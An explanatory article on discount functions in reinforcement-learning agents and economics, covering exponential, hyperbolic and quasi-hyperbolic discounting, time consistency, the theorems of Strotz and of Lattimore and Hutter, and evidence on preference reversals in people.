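# Exponential, hyperbolic and receding-horizon discounting in reinforcement-learning agents

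## The basic ideas of discounting and consistent planning

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to describe how people trade money now against money later, and computer scientists build it into reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring them reward. In exponential discounting, the standard method, each step of delay multiplies the weight by the same constant. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward after a delay of t has weight 1/(1+kt), which falls steeply at first and slowly later. Many planning programs instead use a receding horizon, ignoring everything beyond a window of fixed length that moves forward as they act.

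The discounting method affects how far ahead an agent looks and can also determine whether it keeps to its plans. Some agents choose the best course for next month, learn nothing new in the meantime, and then do something else when the month arrives. Whether this happens depends partly on the shape of the discount function and partly on whether the agent restarts the discounting from the present each time it decides.

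### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the current state of its environment at each step and picks an action. For example, a state might be the position of a self-driving vehicle or the health of a patient, and an action might be a direction of movement or a choice of medication (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). The agent then receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state, possibly at random. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

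An agent learns by improving its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. It aims to increase the return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, usually with later rewards scaled down. Because the return depends partly on chance, algorithms work with its average, called the expected return. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy after that, so the agent can use it to compare actions directly.

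Many tasks are divided into episodes, which are bounded runs, such as a game of chess, after which the environment and the reward total are reset. The length of an episode need not be known in advance. For example, the length of a chatbot conversation depends on both what the chatbot does and how the user responds (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Other tasks, such as running a chemical plant, have no natural end, so a plain sum of rewards can grow without limit.

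### The discount factor and the effective horizon

A discount function d(t) gives the weight that an agent attaches to a reward t steps ahead, with d(0) = 1 for a reward received now. Exponential discounting sets d(t) = γ^t, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a constant between 0 and 1. If r_t is the reward at step t, the return from that step is

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … = r_t + γ G_{t+1}.

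The return from the current step equals the immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the return from the next step. An algorithm can therefore estimate the value of one state from the immediate reward and its estimate for the next state, without waiting to observe all later rewards.

With a discount factor of γ = 0, the agent maximizes only the immediate reward. As γ approaches 1, it gives more weight to later rewards. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the usual measure of how far ahead it looks.

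| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Delay that halves a reward's weight | Weight of a reward 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | about 7 steps | about 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | about 69 steps | about 0.37 |
| 1 | unlimited | none | 1 |

The sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, also equals the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). This horizon is only a rough guide to how far ahead rewards can affect the agent's choices. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that discounted rewards become very small after that many steps. This is true of each reward far enough ahead, but at γ = 0.99 about 37% of the total weight still lies more than 100 steps ahead, and a large enough reward there can still determine what the agent does.

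The horizon is measured in steps, so its duration depends on how long each step lasts. In Murphy's example, a discount factor of 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second gives an agent a horizon of about two seconds. With the same factor, an agent that acts once a day would have a horizon of nearly three weeks.

### Why designers discount

One reason is arithmetic. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is below 1, no return can exceed 1/(1−γ). Without discounting, a policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 1 at every other step both have an infinite return in a task that never ends, and the sum gives no ground for preferring the first. (Designers can also compare average reward per step, which avoids the problem in a different way.)

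Discounting can also represent the chance that the run ends. Suppose that at each step the run continues with probability γ. The agent then has probability γ^t of still being there to collect a reward t steps ahead, so weighting the reward by γ^t gives its expected value. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, stress that this reading assumes the risk is the same at every step and the agent knows exactly what it is. If the designer knows the length of the task beforehand, this rationale no longer applies, and Murphy notes that γ can then be 1.

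Discounting also helps the learning itself. Many algorithms start with arbitrary value estimates and repeatedly revise them using the relation between one state and the next. As Chen and colleagues explain, one full round of revision shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its former size. When γ is below 1, repeated rounds therefore approach a single answer from any starting point. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon, so a far-sighted agent takes longer to compute. For this reason, engineers commonly discount even in episodic tasks, where the sum would be finite anyway. They often tune γ as a setting of the learning algorithm, so its value may be a poor guide to how patient they wanted the agent to be.

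Designers sometimes want an agent to be impatient. A robot that receives a reward of 1 for escaping a maze and nothing otherwise has no reason to hurry if γ = 1, because a slow escape scores as much as a quick one. At γ = 0.99, an exit reached in 15 steps is worth 0.86 and one reached in 17 steps is worth 0.84, a small difference but enough to favour the shorter route. Similarly, a fixed interest rate makes a later dollar worth less by a constant proportion per period. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, also describe the opposite policy of omitting the discount and relying on the environment's own penalties for delay and risks of waiting. They find this elegant but observe that a discount gives the designer an explicit way to adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

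The exponential form came to computer science from economics, where the usual source is a 1937 paper by Paul Samuelson. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure how much satisfaction a person draws from income, rather than to study time. He needed a situation that would force the person to compare differences in satisfaction, so he considered someone spreading a sum of money over a period. He supposed that the person discounts future satisfaction at a constant rate, adds up the satisfaction of every moment, and chooses the spending pattern with the highest total. This is the discounted utility model, and Samuelson himself thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way.

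His equations described someone who decides at the start how to spend over the whole period. He noted that the results would be the same if the person discounted afresh from each present moment. That is true for his exponential weights, but in general the two procedures can lead to different behaviour.

### A choice between 100 and 110 dollars

An agent can have either 100 dollars on day 30 or 110 dollars on day 31. It judges the choice on day 0 and again on day 30, when the 100 dollars is available immediately and the 110 dollars is a day away. The amounts and dates stay fixed, and the agent learns nothing in between. According to Lattimore and Hutter, many people prefer the 110 dollars when both payments are a month away, but switch to the 100 dollars on day 30.

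If an agent values money in proportion to its amount, its choice between a payment of 100 on day 30 and one of 110 on day 31 depends only on the ratio of the day-31 weight to the day-30 weight. Waiting is better if this ratio is more than 100/110, or about 0.91. The agent keeps to its plan if the ratio stays on the same side of 0.91 from day 0 to day 30.

More generally, an agent is time consistent if the plan it judges best now is still the one it judges best later, provided nothing unexpected has happened. Lattimore and Hutter's strict definition requires that the weights an agent uses at different dates lead to the same action in every situation it could reach, in every possible environment. An agent that waits for the 110 dollars may therefore still be time inconsistent, because it might change its plan when offered a different pair of amounts.

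Suppose an agent's discount function has the values d(0) = 1, d(1) = 0.8, d(30) = 0.50 and d(31) = 0.49. The first day of delay reduces a reward's weight by 20%, while the thirty-first reduces it by only 2%. On day 0, the 100 dollars due on day 30 is worth 50 to this agent and the 110 dollars due on day 31 is worth 53.9, so it plans to wait. These four values do not determine what it does when day 30 arrives.

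Under anchored discounting, the agent attaches its weights to fixed dates, usually counted from the start of an episode, and never resets them. When day 30 arrives, it still has a weight of 0.50 and day 31 still has a weight of 0.49, so the agent waits as it planned. Under re-anchored (or sliding) discounting, the agent attaches its weights to delay from the present, so the whole curve restarts at each step. When day 30 arrives, it has a weight of 1 and day 31 has a weight of 0.8. The 100 dollars is then worth 100 and the 110 dollars is worth 88, so the agent takes the 100 dollars.

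An anchored agent weights a reward due at date t by d(t) whatever today's date is, while a re-anchored agent at date k weights it by d(t−k). Lattimore and Hutter also let the curve itself change with the agent's age, as when people grow less short-sighted over the years. The older literature mostly assumed re-anchoring. Under that assumption, Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that only exponential discounting is time-consistent, which fits Samuelson's remark that restarting his weights made no difference.

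### Two kinds of preference reversal

The phrase "preference reversal" covers two different events, and the same invented agent shows both.

| Date of judgment | Options | Worth of the 100 dollars | Worth of the 110 dollars | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100 on day 0, or 110 on day 1 | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| Day 0 | 100 on day 30, or 110 on day 31 | 50 | 53.9 | 110 |
| Day 30, anchored | 100 on day 30, or 110 on day 31 | 50 | 53.9 | 110 |
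| Day 30, re-anchored | 100 on day 30, or 110 on day 31 | 100 | 88 | 100 |

The agent makes both judgments on day 0, but adding thirty days to both payments flips its choice. This is a static preference reversal. The two judgments concern different choices, so someone could hold both for life without ever abandoning a plan. A plan reversal requires time to pass. Only the re-anchored agent reverses its plan, deciding on day 0 to wait and then taking the 100 dollars on day 30 without having learned anything new.

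Writers often move from static reversals to time inconsistency without separating the two. Fedus and colleagues, for instance, imagine a stranger who offers a million dollars today or 1.1 million tomorrow, then a million in 365 days or 1.1 million in 366. Many people would take the million today but wait the extra day for the larger sum a year from now. They are comparing both pairs at the same moment, so this is a static reversal, but the paper goes straight on to discuss which discount functions are time-consistent. That step is valid if the discount weights move forward with the present, but not if they stay anchored to fixed dates.

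Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties of preferences. Preferences are stationary if adding the same delay to both options never changes the choice, which rules out static reversals. They are time-consistent if moving the date of judgment never changes the choice between two fixed payments, which rules out plan reversals. They are time-invariant if only the delay from the moment of judgment matters, which is the same as re-anchoring. Any two of these properties imply the third. A static reversal is therefore evidence of a coming plan reversal only if the person's preferences are time-invariant. Halevy notes that most of the literature has assumed time invariance without stating it.

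Stationarity and time consistency do not always go together in people's choices. Halevy asked students to choose between payments a week apart, some immediate and some a few weeks off, and asked them again once those weeks had passed. More than half were time-consistent, but about a quarter of these had non-stationary preferences. Of those who were inconsistent, about half had stationary preferences. Judging time consistency from a single day's answers would have misclassified both of these subgroups. In a related example, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes preferences about which days to drink wine that violate stationarity, though a person who has them need not disagree with their future self about whether to have wine on day 10.

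A change of plan counts as a reversal only if the agent has learned nothing new. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, contrast a person who joins a gym and breaks a leg with one who joins and simply stops going. The broken leg is a good reason to drop the plan, so only the second person shows a plan reversal. The two cases can be hard to tell apart in data. *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* considers studies that ask for a choice, let information arrive, and ask again. For a broad class of preferences, such a study can reject time consistency only if the second ranking of some pair of options is always, not just often, the opposite of the first, which rarely happens.

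### Naive, sophisticated and precommitted agents

An agent whose discount weights restart at each step can later abandon its plan. A naive agent does not foresee this, and on day 0 it expects to wait for the 110 dollars. A sophisticated agent predicts that it will take the 100 dollars on day 30 and chooses the best plan that it will actually carry out. A precommitted agent binds itself to its first plan, for example by paying a small fee on day 0 to have the 100-dollar option withdrawn.

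## Why a fixed discount factor gives consistent plans

Under exponential discounting, a reward has γ times the weight of one that arrives a step earlier, whatever the dates. The ratio of γ^31 to γ^30 is γ, and so is the ratio of γ to 1. An agent that restarts its weights at 1 on day 30 therefore compares day 30 with day 31 as it did on day 0. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, explained this with calendar years. If the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957, a person dividing consumption between them will make the same decision in 1956 as in 1957.

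Given a choice between 100 dollars on day 30 and 110 dollars on day 31, an agent does better to wait if the weight it gives day 31, divided by the weight it gives day 30, is above about 0.91. An agent with a daily discount factor of 0.95 would therefore wait, while one with a factor of 0.9 would take the 100 dollars.

| Discount factor | Date of judgment | Worth of the 100 dollars | Worth of the 110 dollars | Choice |
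|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Day 0 | 4.24 | 4.20 | 100 |
| 0.9 | Day 30 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.95 | Day 0 | 21.46 | 22.43 | 110 |
| 0.95 | Day 30 | 100 | 104.50 | 110 |

Over the thirty days, the discounted values of both payments grow by the same factor, about 23.6 for the first agent and 4.7 for the second, so the payment that was worth more to each agent at the start is still worth more at the end.

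The same comparison can be made with rates. According to *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), an agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate. Going from 100 to 110 in a day is a continuous growth rate of about 9.5%. The discount rate is about 10.5% a day at γ = 0.9 and 5.1% at γ = 0.95, so the agent again takes the 100 in the first case and waits for the 110 in the second. Because the discount rate never changes, the choice does not depend on when the agent makes the comparison.

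A consistent agent can still act differently as time passes. Tannira and Bettencourt consider an agent with a constant discount rate of 5% and a reward that grows by the same amount each day. As the reward gets larger, its percentage growth slows, falling to 5% on day 20, when the agent collects. The agent chooses day 20 whether it decides on day 5 or on day 15, so its switch from waiting to collecting was part of the plan.

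The argument extends from pairs of payments to whole plans. If a plan pays r_t at each date t, its value from date k onwards is

r_k + γ r_{k+1} + γ² r_{k+2} + … = (1/γ^k) × (γ^k r_k + γ^{k+1} r_{k+1} + …).

The bracket on the right is the day-0 value of the same rewards. Moving from day 0 to day k multiplies the value of every remaining plan by 1/γ^k, so their ranking stays the same. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) expresses this in terms of value functions: if discounting starts at a later step, the values are proportional to the ordinary ones under exponential discounting, but not under other curves.

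The result still holds when events are random. Suppose the agent's plan is optimal on day 0, but in some situation it might reach on day 30, a different course would be better from then on. Planning to switch to that course in that situation would also raise the plan's value on day 0, because the agent ranks the continuations the same way on both dates. The original plan would then not have been optimal. Wei and Yong (2025), in *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon*, prove the equivalent result for systems that change continuously and randomly.

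### The Bellman equation

The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, uses this property to compute the best policy. If V(s) is the value of state s to an agent that acts optimally, then

V(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of [ r(s, a) + γ × the expected value of V(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. No date appears in the equation. A single value function serves on day 3 and on day 300, and so does a single policy, provided the state includes everything that matters for what comes next.

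In the dollar example, the state would include the number of days left until the first payment. At γ = 0.95, the agent on day 30 compares 100 with 0.95 × 110 = 104.5, so the state on that day has value 104.5. The state on day 29 has value 0.95 × 104.5, and repeating the multiplication back to day 0 gives 22.43, as in the table. The day-0 value is therefore calculated from the choice that the agent will make on day 30.

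Temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, applies the same recursion to experience. After moving from s to s′ and receiving reward r, the agent adjusts its estimate by

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ],

where α is a small step size. As *General non-linear Bellman equations* (2019) notes, this lets an agent learn without a model of its environment. The agent uses its stored estimate V(s′) in place of the rewards that follow s′, and multiplies by γ because those rewards are one step further away from s than from s′.

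That shortcut fails for an agent that restarts a non-exponential curve at every step. Suppose the weights are 1/(1+t), state A gives a reward of 100 immediately, and state B gives a reward of 1,000 after nine steps. On arrival, both states are worth 100. One step earlier, the reward in A is one step away and worth 50, while the reward in B is ten steps away and worth about 91. An algorithm that stores only the value 100 for each state cannot recover this difference. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) point out in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that the multiplier it would need rises as the delay grows, in this case from 1/2 to 10/11. Fedus and colleagues report that researchers first assumed hyperbolic discounting was unsuited to temporal-difference methods, and that simple modifications of those methods proved inconsistent.

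Ko and Huh (2026) distinguish two properties of exponential discounting in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*. Let D(s, t) be the weight that an agent at date s gives to a reward at date t. The weights are multiplicative if D(s, t) = D(s, u) × D(u, t) for every date u between s and t, as the Bellman recursion requires. They are time-homogeneous if D depends only on the delay t − s, so that the agent re-anchors the same discount curve at each new date. Under mild technical conditions, only exponential weights have both properties.

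An anchored curve is multiplicative once the agent rescales it so that the present has weight 1. The recursion still works, but its multiplier, d(t+1)/d(t), generally changes with the date, so the agent needs a value function and a policy that take the date as an input. Moghimi and colleagues compute these backwards from a known final date, which they need because a hyperbolic multiplier approaches 1 over time, so repeated updates no longer shrink errors by a fixed proportion.

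A re-anchored curve that is not exponential lacks the multiplicative property, so the ordinary recursion fails. Ko and Huh write in their abstract that Bellman recursions collapse under non-exponential discounting in general, but by their own classification this happens only when the weights are re-anchored. In *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, Ekeland and Lazrak (2008) derive a replacement equation in continuous time for a planner who foresees its own changes of mind. The equation has an extra term that depends on the whole solution, and it reduces to the usual equation when the discount rate is constant.

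### Strotz's theorem

Strotz considered a person who has a fixed stock of consumption to spread over a period. The best plan makes the discounted benefit of a little more consumption equal at all dates, since otherwise the person could gain by moving some from one date to another. At a later date the person solves the problem again for the remaining stock, using the same discount curve shifted to start at that date.

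When a person replans at a later date, the new plan matches the rest of the original only if the discount curve, now measured from the later date, falls at the same proportional rate at each remaining date as it did before. Because the person may replan at any time, this must hold for every later date. The proportional rate of decline must therefore be the same at all delays, so the curve must be k^t for some constant k, where t is the delay. Strotz called this the "harmony case" and showed that the condition is necessary and sufficient.

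*Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on rewards for robots that handle objects, uses a shorter derivation. It assumes that an extra delay reduces a reward's weight D by the same proportion however long the wait already is, so D(t+s) = D(t) × D(s). The logarithm of D therefore adds up over delays, so it must be a straight line, and D(t) = e^(−λt) for some constant λ. For a controller that acts every h seconds, the discount factor per step is e^(−λh). Halving the interval between actions therefore requires replacing a factor of 0.95 with its square root, about 0.975, to keep the same preferences in real time. The paper calls its starting assumption time consistency, but the assumption is stationarity. The two are equivalent only for an agent that always measures delays from the present.

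Strotz stated this restriction explicitly, distinguishing between how far away a date is and which date it is. Someone may value champagne on 26 September more highly because it is their birthday, and this extra weight does not change as the day approaches. Strotz included such effects in the satisfaction a person gets at each date, and his theorem does not limit them. He also extended the result to many goods and more complicated constraints, as long as the present date matters only by shifting the discount curve.

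### Lattimore and Hutter's theorem

In their 2011 model, Lattimore and Hutter dropped the assumption that an agent applies the same discount curve from each new date. Let w_k(t) be the weight that the agent at date k gives to a reward at date t. The model lets this list of weights change freely from one date k to the next, and it includes anchored and re-anchored agents as special cases.

Their theorem, counting dates from 0, is that the agent is time-consistent exactly when, for every date k, there is a positive number α_k such that

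w_k(t) = α_k × w_0(t) for all t ≥ k.

For plans to stay consistent, each later list of discount weights must be a multiple of the first list over the remaining dates. Weights on past dates don't matter, because no choice can change those rewards.

Such weights are consistent. The value of a plan is the sum of its expected rewards, each multiplied by its weight, so multiplying all the weights by α_k multiplies the value of every plan by α_k and leaves the ranking unchanged.

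To prove the converse, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, construct a test that detects any agent whose weights break the rule. Suppose first that some future date has zero weight in one list and positive weight in the other. If the agent must choose between a reward on that date and nothing, it is indifferent under the first list but strictly prefers the reward under the second, so the two lists have different sets of best policies.

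Suppose instead that the two lists give nonzero weight to the same dates but are not multiples of each other. Then for some date t₁ and a later date t₂, the ratio of the t₂ weight to the t₁ weight differs between the lists. An agent choosing between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂ prefers to wait whenever this ratio is above r. If r is halfway between the two ratios, the agent waits under one list and takes the earlier reward under the other, so it is not time-consistent.

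The invented agent from the previous section has d(0) = 1, d(1) = 0.8, d(30) = 0.50 and d(31) = 0.49. The ratio of its day-31 weight to its day-30 weight is 0.98 on day 0 and 0.8 after a restart on day 30. The halfway point between these ratios is 0.89, so the test is a choice between 89 dollars on day 30 and 100 dollars on day 31. On day 0 the agent values these at 44.5 and 49, so it plans to wait. On day 30 it values them at 89 and 80, so it takes the 89 dollars. Any day-30 payment between 80 and 98 dollars would cause the same reversal. Outside that range the agent keeps to its plan, so it can be inconsistent by the theorem's standard and still behave consistently in many tasks.

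Strotz's result follows from the theorem. If the discount curve restarts at each step, then w_1(t) = d(t−1), and the theorem requires this to equal α_1 × d(t) for every t from 1 onwards. Each weight is therefore the previous one divided by α_1. Since d(0) = 1, this gives d(t) = γ^t with γ = 1/α_1. A discount factor of 1 meets the theorem's condition if the total reward stays finite. A factor of 0 does not, because an agent that cares only about the present step is indifferent today between all plans for tomorrow, but will prefer some of them to others when tomorrow comes.

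### Anchored curves and fixed lifetimes

A designer can make any discount curve consistent by anchoring it to fixed dates rather than restarting it at each step. The lists of discount weights used at different steps are then identical on the remaining dates, so α_k = 1 for every k. The table applies the theorem to several common schemes.

| Scheme | Weight at date k of a reward at date t | Multiple of the first list? |
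|---|---|---|
| Exponential, restarted | γ^(t−k) | Yes, with α_k = 1/γ^k |
| Hyperbolic, anchored | 1/(1+t) | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Power, anchored | 1/t^β, with β > 1 and dates counted from 1 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, restarted | 1/(1+t−k) | No |
| Constant window of H steps | 1 if t−k < H, otherwise 0 | No |

Under fixed-lifetime discounting, an agent gives full weight to every reward before date m and none to rewards from m onwards. If m is 40, it plans on day 0 to wait for the 110 dollars, and it does wait on day 30. If m is 31, the later payment does not count, so the agent takes the 100 dollars, as planned. As m approaches, the agent stops making investments that would pay off too late. It may therefore act differently in otherwise identical situations on different dates, but it planned to from the start. Lattimore and Hutter's main reservation is the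 practical one that the designer has to know the lifetime in advance.

Power discounting needs no final date. With β = 2, an agent at step 100 gives a reward about 41 steps ahead half the weight of an immediate one. At step 1,000, it gives that weight to a reward about 414 steps ahead. The agent becomes more far-sighted in proportion to its age, but never departs from its earlier plan. Lattimore and Hutter note that Samuelson's discounted utility model could not include this agent, because that model's weights depend only on the delay.

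Anchoring also matters for groups. Suppose two people with daily discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 decide jointly by averaging their weights. Each is consistent alone, but the averaged weights are not exponential. They shrink by a factor of 0.945 over the first day and about 0.985 over the thirty-first. Suppose the pair can have 100 dollars on day 30 or 103 on day 31. If they restart their weights each day, they initially plan to wait for the 103 but take the 100 when day 30 arrives. If they keep their day-0 weights, they wait. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, make a similar argument against the claim that group preferences are generally inconsistent unless one member dictates them. Group preferences may be consistent if the group gives up time invariance, as the pair does by keeping its day-0 weights. The drawback in this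 example is that the impatient member's share of the combined weight falls from a half to about 5% by day 30.

### Weights that are almost consistent

Computers round numbers and planners cut calculations short, so the weights in a real system may not satisfy the theorem exactly. Lattimore and Hutter's continuity theorem limits the damage. It measures regret, the difference between the value of the best initial plan and the value of what the agent actually does when it replans at every step, both judged by the first date's weights. With dates counted from 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the 2013 version states that

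regret ≤ ε + Δ(1,2) + Δ(2,3) + … + Δ(T−1,T).

Here Δ(k,k+1) is the difference between the weights at dates k and k+1, summed over the dates still to come. T is a date late enough that rewards from then on are worth at most ε, whatever the agent does.

The proof bounds the gap in value between the first date's best plan and the agent's actual behaviour, moving forward one date at a time. Switching from the first date's weights to the second's changes this gap by at most Δ(1,2), because no reward exceeds 1. The second date's best plan is at least as good as the first date's under these new weights, so substituting it cannot shrink the gap. Each repetition adds one more Δ to the bound, until the remaining gap is only ε.

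The differences between the lists are meaningful only if the lists share a common scale. Restarted exponential weights differ by a total of 1 from each date to the next, even though the agent's regret is zero. Dividing each list by its scale factor α_k removes these differences without changing the agent's behaviour.

Lattimore and Hutter apply the theorem to an agent that has consistent weights but can compute only N steps ahead. Each step brings one new date into view, and only that date's weight changes. The theorem limits regret to roughly the sum of the weights from date N to date 2N. For γ = 0.9 and N = 50, this limit is about 0.05, while the agent could earn almost 10 in weighted reward over the first 50 steps. For γ = 0.99 and the same N, the limit is about 23 out of a possible 40. The lookahead has to be several times the effective horizon before the guarantee becomes useful. The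 guarantee is not useful for an agent that values everything inside its moving window equally, and Lattimore and Hutter describe a task in which such an agent earns nothing.

Small differences can also add up. In an example from the 2011 paper, the weights at neighbouring dates differ by a total of δ, which can be arbitrarily small. With δ = 0.01 and a run of 1,000 steps, the regret is about 10. The individual weights are also only 0.01, so the agent loses almost everything it could have earned. "Nearly consistent" therefore has to mean that the accumulated differences are small compared with the value at stake.

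### What consistency does not guarantee

A consistent agent can be extremely impatient. With γ = 0.5, it prefers 100 dollars today to 190 tomorrow, and it makes the same choice for any later pair of days. Strotz acknowledges in a footnote that a person who keeps breaking plans might behave more conservatively than a consistent person with a lower discount factor.

A consistent plan can still be ruinous. Tannira and Bettencourt describe an agent facing a loss that grows more slowly than its discount rate. If a debt of 100 grows by 3% per step and γ is 0.95, paying at the next step costs the equivalent of 97.85 now, so delay always looks better. The agent never pays, and the debt keeps growing. Unlike a procrastinator, the agent never intended to pay, so it breaks no plan. The theorems also place no conditions on what earns the reward, so an agent pursues a badly chosen reward just as steadily.

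The guarantee also fails if someone changes γ. Fedus and colleagues cite methods that adjust the discount factor during training, partly to keep learning stable. An agent that planned at γ = 0.9 to take the 100 dollars will wait for the 110 if its designers have raised γ to 0.95 by day 30, because the new weights are not a constant multiple of the old ones. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents that apply a new factor to the whole future at each step, and treats their successive decisions as moves in a game because the objective changes each time. The factor can vary by date without causing this conflict if each value is tied to a fixed interval. For example, if the agent always applies 0.95 to the step from day 30 to day 31, its plan for those days holds whatever factors apply to other steps.

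Finally, the theorems describe agents that correctly find the best plan for their weights, but a learning agent works from estimates. At γ = 0.95, the agent prefers the 110 dollars by a margin of 4.5. If it underestimates the later payment by more than about 4.3%, it takes the 100 instead. Its estimates may also shift as training continues between day 0 and day 30, and this may change its choice even though its discounting stays the same. This problem is especially serious for far-sighted agents. Moghimi and colleagues note that the variance of temporal-difference updates grows sharply as γ approaches 1, which makes training unstable and slow to converge.

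## Hyperbolic discounting and the reversals it causes

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps ahead has the weight

d(t) = 1/(1+kt),

where the constant k sets how steeply the curve falls at first. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first step of delay therefore multiplies a reward's weight by 1/2, the second by 2/3 and the third by 3/4. These one-step factors keep rising towards 1, so the hundredth step reduces the weight by only about 1%. In general, the factor for the step from t to t+1 is (1+kt)/(1+kt+k). Unlike restarting an exponential curve, restarting a hyperbola puts every future reward back on a steeper part of the curve.

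### The crossover point

Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.2 per day, always measures delays from the current day, and can choose between 100 dollars on day 30 and 110 dollars on day 31.

| Date of judgment | Days until the 100 dollars | Worth of the 100 dollars | Worth of the 110 dollars | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 30 | 14.29 | 15.28 | 110 |
| Day 20 | 10 | 33.33 | 34.38 | 110 |
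| Day 25 | 5 | 50 | 50 | Indifferent |
| Day 28 | 2 | 71.43 | 68.75 | 100 |
| Day 30 | 0 | 100 | 91.67 | 100 |

The agent plans to wait for the larger, later reward until day 25, when the 100 dollars is five days away, but after that it prefers the 100 dollars. An anchored agent with the same curve values the 100 dollars at 14.29 and the later reward at 15.28 on every date, so it waits.

For a reward A and a larger reward B that arrives τ days later, the two discounted values are equal when the smaller reward is t* days away, where

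t* = Aτ/(B−A) − 1/k.

In the example this is 10 − 5 = 5 days. If k is below 0.1, t* is negative and the agent waits on every date. However large k is, t* stays below 10, so no hyperbolic discounter prefers the 100 dollars from more than ten days away. With k = 0.2, raising the later payment above 120 dollars also removes the reversal.

### Quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Economists often use a simpler curve with a similar effect. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting sets

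d(0) = 1, and d(t) = βγ^t for t = 1, 2, 3, …,

where β lies between 0 and 1. The penalty β applies once to everything later than the present step, and γ applies again for each step of delay. With β = 1 this is ordinary exponential discounting. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed the form in 1968, and David Laibson made it popular in the 1990s.

With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.98, the quasi-hyperbolic agent's first one-step factor is 0.882 and every later one is 0.98. Waiting for the 110 dollars requires a factor above about 0.91, so the agent plans to wait until day 30, when it values the 110 dollars at 97 and takes the 100. *It will be worth it, in the end*, a paper on everyday choices over time, treats the hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic curves as making the same prediction because both produce a reversal. However, the reversal can happen at different times. If offered a binding choice on day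 28, the hyperbolic agent in the table would take the 100 dollars and the quasi-hyperbolic agent would take the 110.

Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, point out two further differences. The quasi-hyperbolic formula does not specify how long "the present" lasts, so a modeller must decide whether the penalty begins after an hour or a month. The curves also separate at long delays, because the hyperbola's discount rate falls towards zero while the quasi-hyperbolic rate stays constant. With the values used here, a reward a year away is weighted 0.0135 under the hyperbola and 0.0006 under the quasi-hyperbolic curve.

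### Evidence from people and animals

Experimenters have fitted hyperbolas to the choices of people, monkeys, rats and pigeons. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, a systematic review, reports that the fit is consistently excellent. In a typical experiment, run by Keren and Roelofsma in 1995, people chose between a smaller sum and a larger one available four weeks later. When the smaller sum was available immediately, 82% chose it, but only 37% did when it was 26 weeks away.

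Exponential discounting at a single rate cannot produce this pattern, but hyperbolic discounting is not the only other explanation. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* notes that exponential discounting can produce it if the smaller reward has a higher discount rate than the larger one. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, describes two more explanations. Daniel Read found evidence that people discount more in total when they consider a period in several parts, whether or not their discount rate falls with delay. Ariel Rubinstein proposed that people look for similarities between options, so they treat 30 days and 31 days as alike and choose by amount, but don't treat today and tomorrow as alike. His experiments found choices that fit this procedure and conflict with hyperbolic discounting.

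All of this evidence concerns static reversals. Testing for plan reversals requires asking the same people again later, which few researchers have done. Read and colleagues compared their own two experiments with three earlier ones. Ainslie and Haendel (1983) offered patients in a substance-abuse programme a choice between a sum of money on Friday and 25% more on Monday. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked people to choose between junk food and fruit a week ahead and again on the day. Sayman and Öncüler (2009) repeated the money experiment with business students.

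| Experiment | Switches to the sooner or more tempting option | Switches the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel, money | 26 | 4 |
| Read and van Leeuwen, food | 70 | 5 |
| Sayman and Öncüler, money | 29 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, first experiment | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, second experiment | 19 | 20 |

In their first experiment, Read and colleagues asked 128 people on four successive Tuesdays to choose between sums such as 20 pounds now and 21 pounds a week later. On the first Tuesday, 47% took the smaller sum when it was immediate, compared with 38% or 39% when it was further off. This is a mild static reversal, yet people were no more likely to take a given smaller sum as its date approached. The second experiment gave participants an unexpected chance to revise their choice three weeks later, and the result was the same. Across both experiments, the researchers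 estimated that between 43% and 58% of switches go in the impatient direction.

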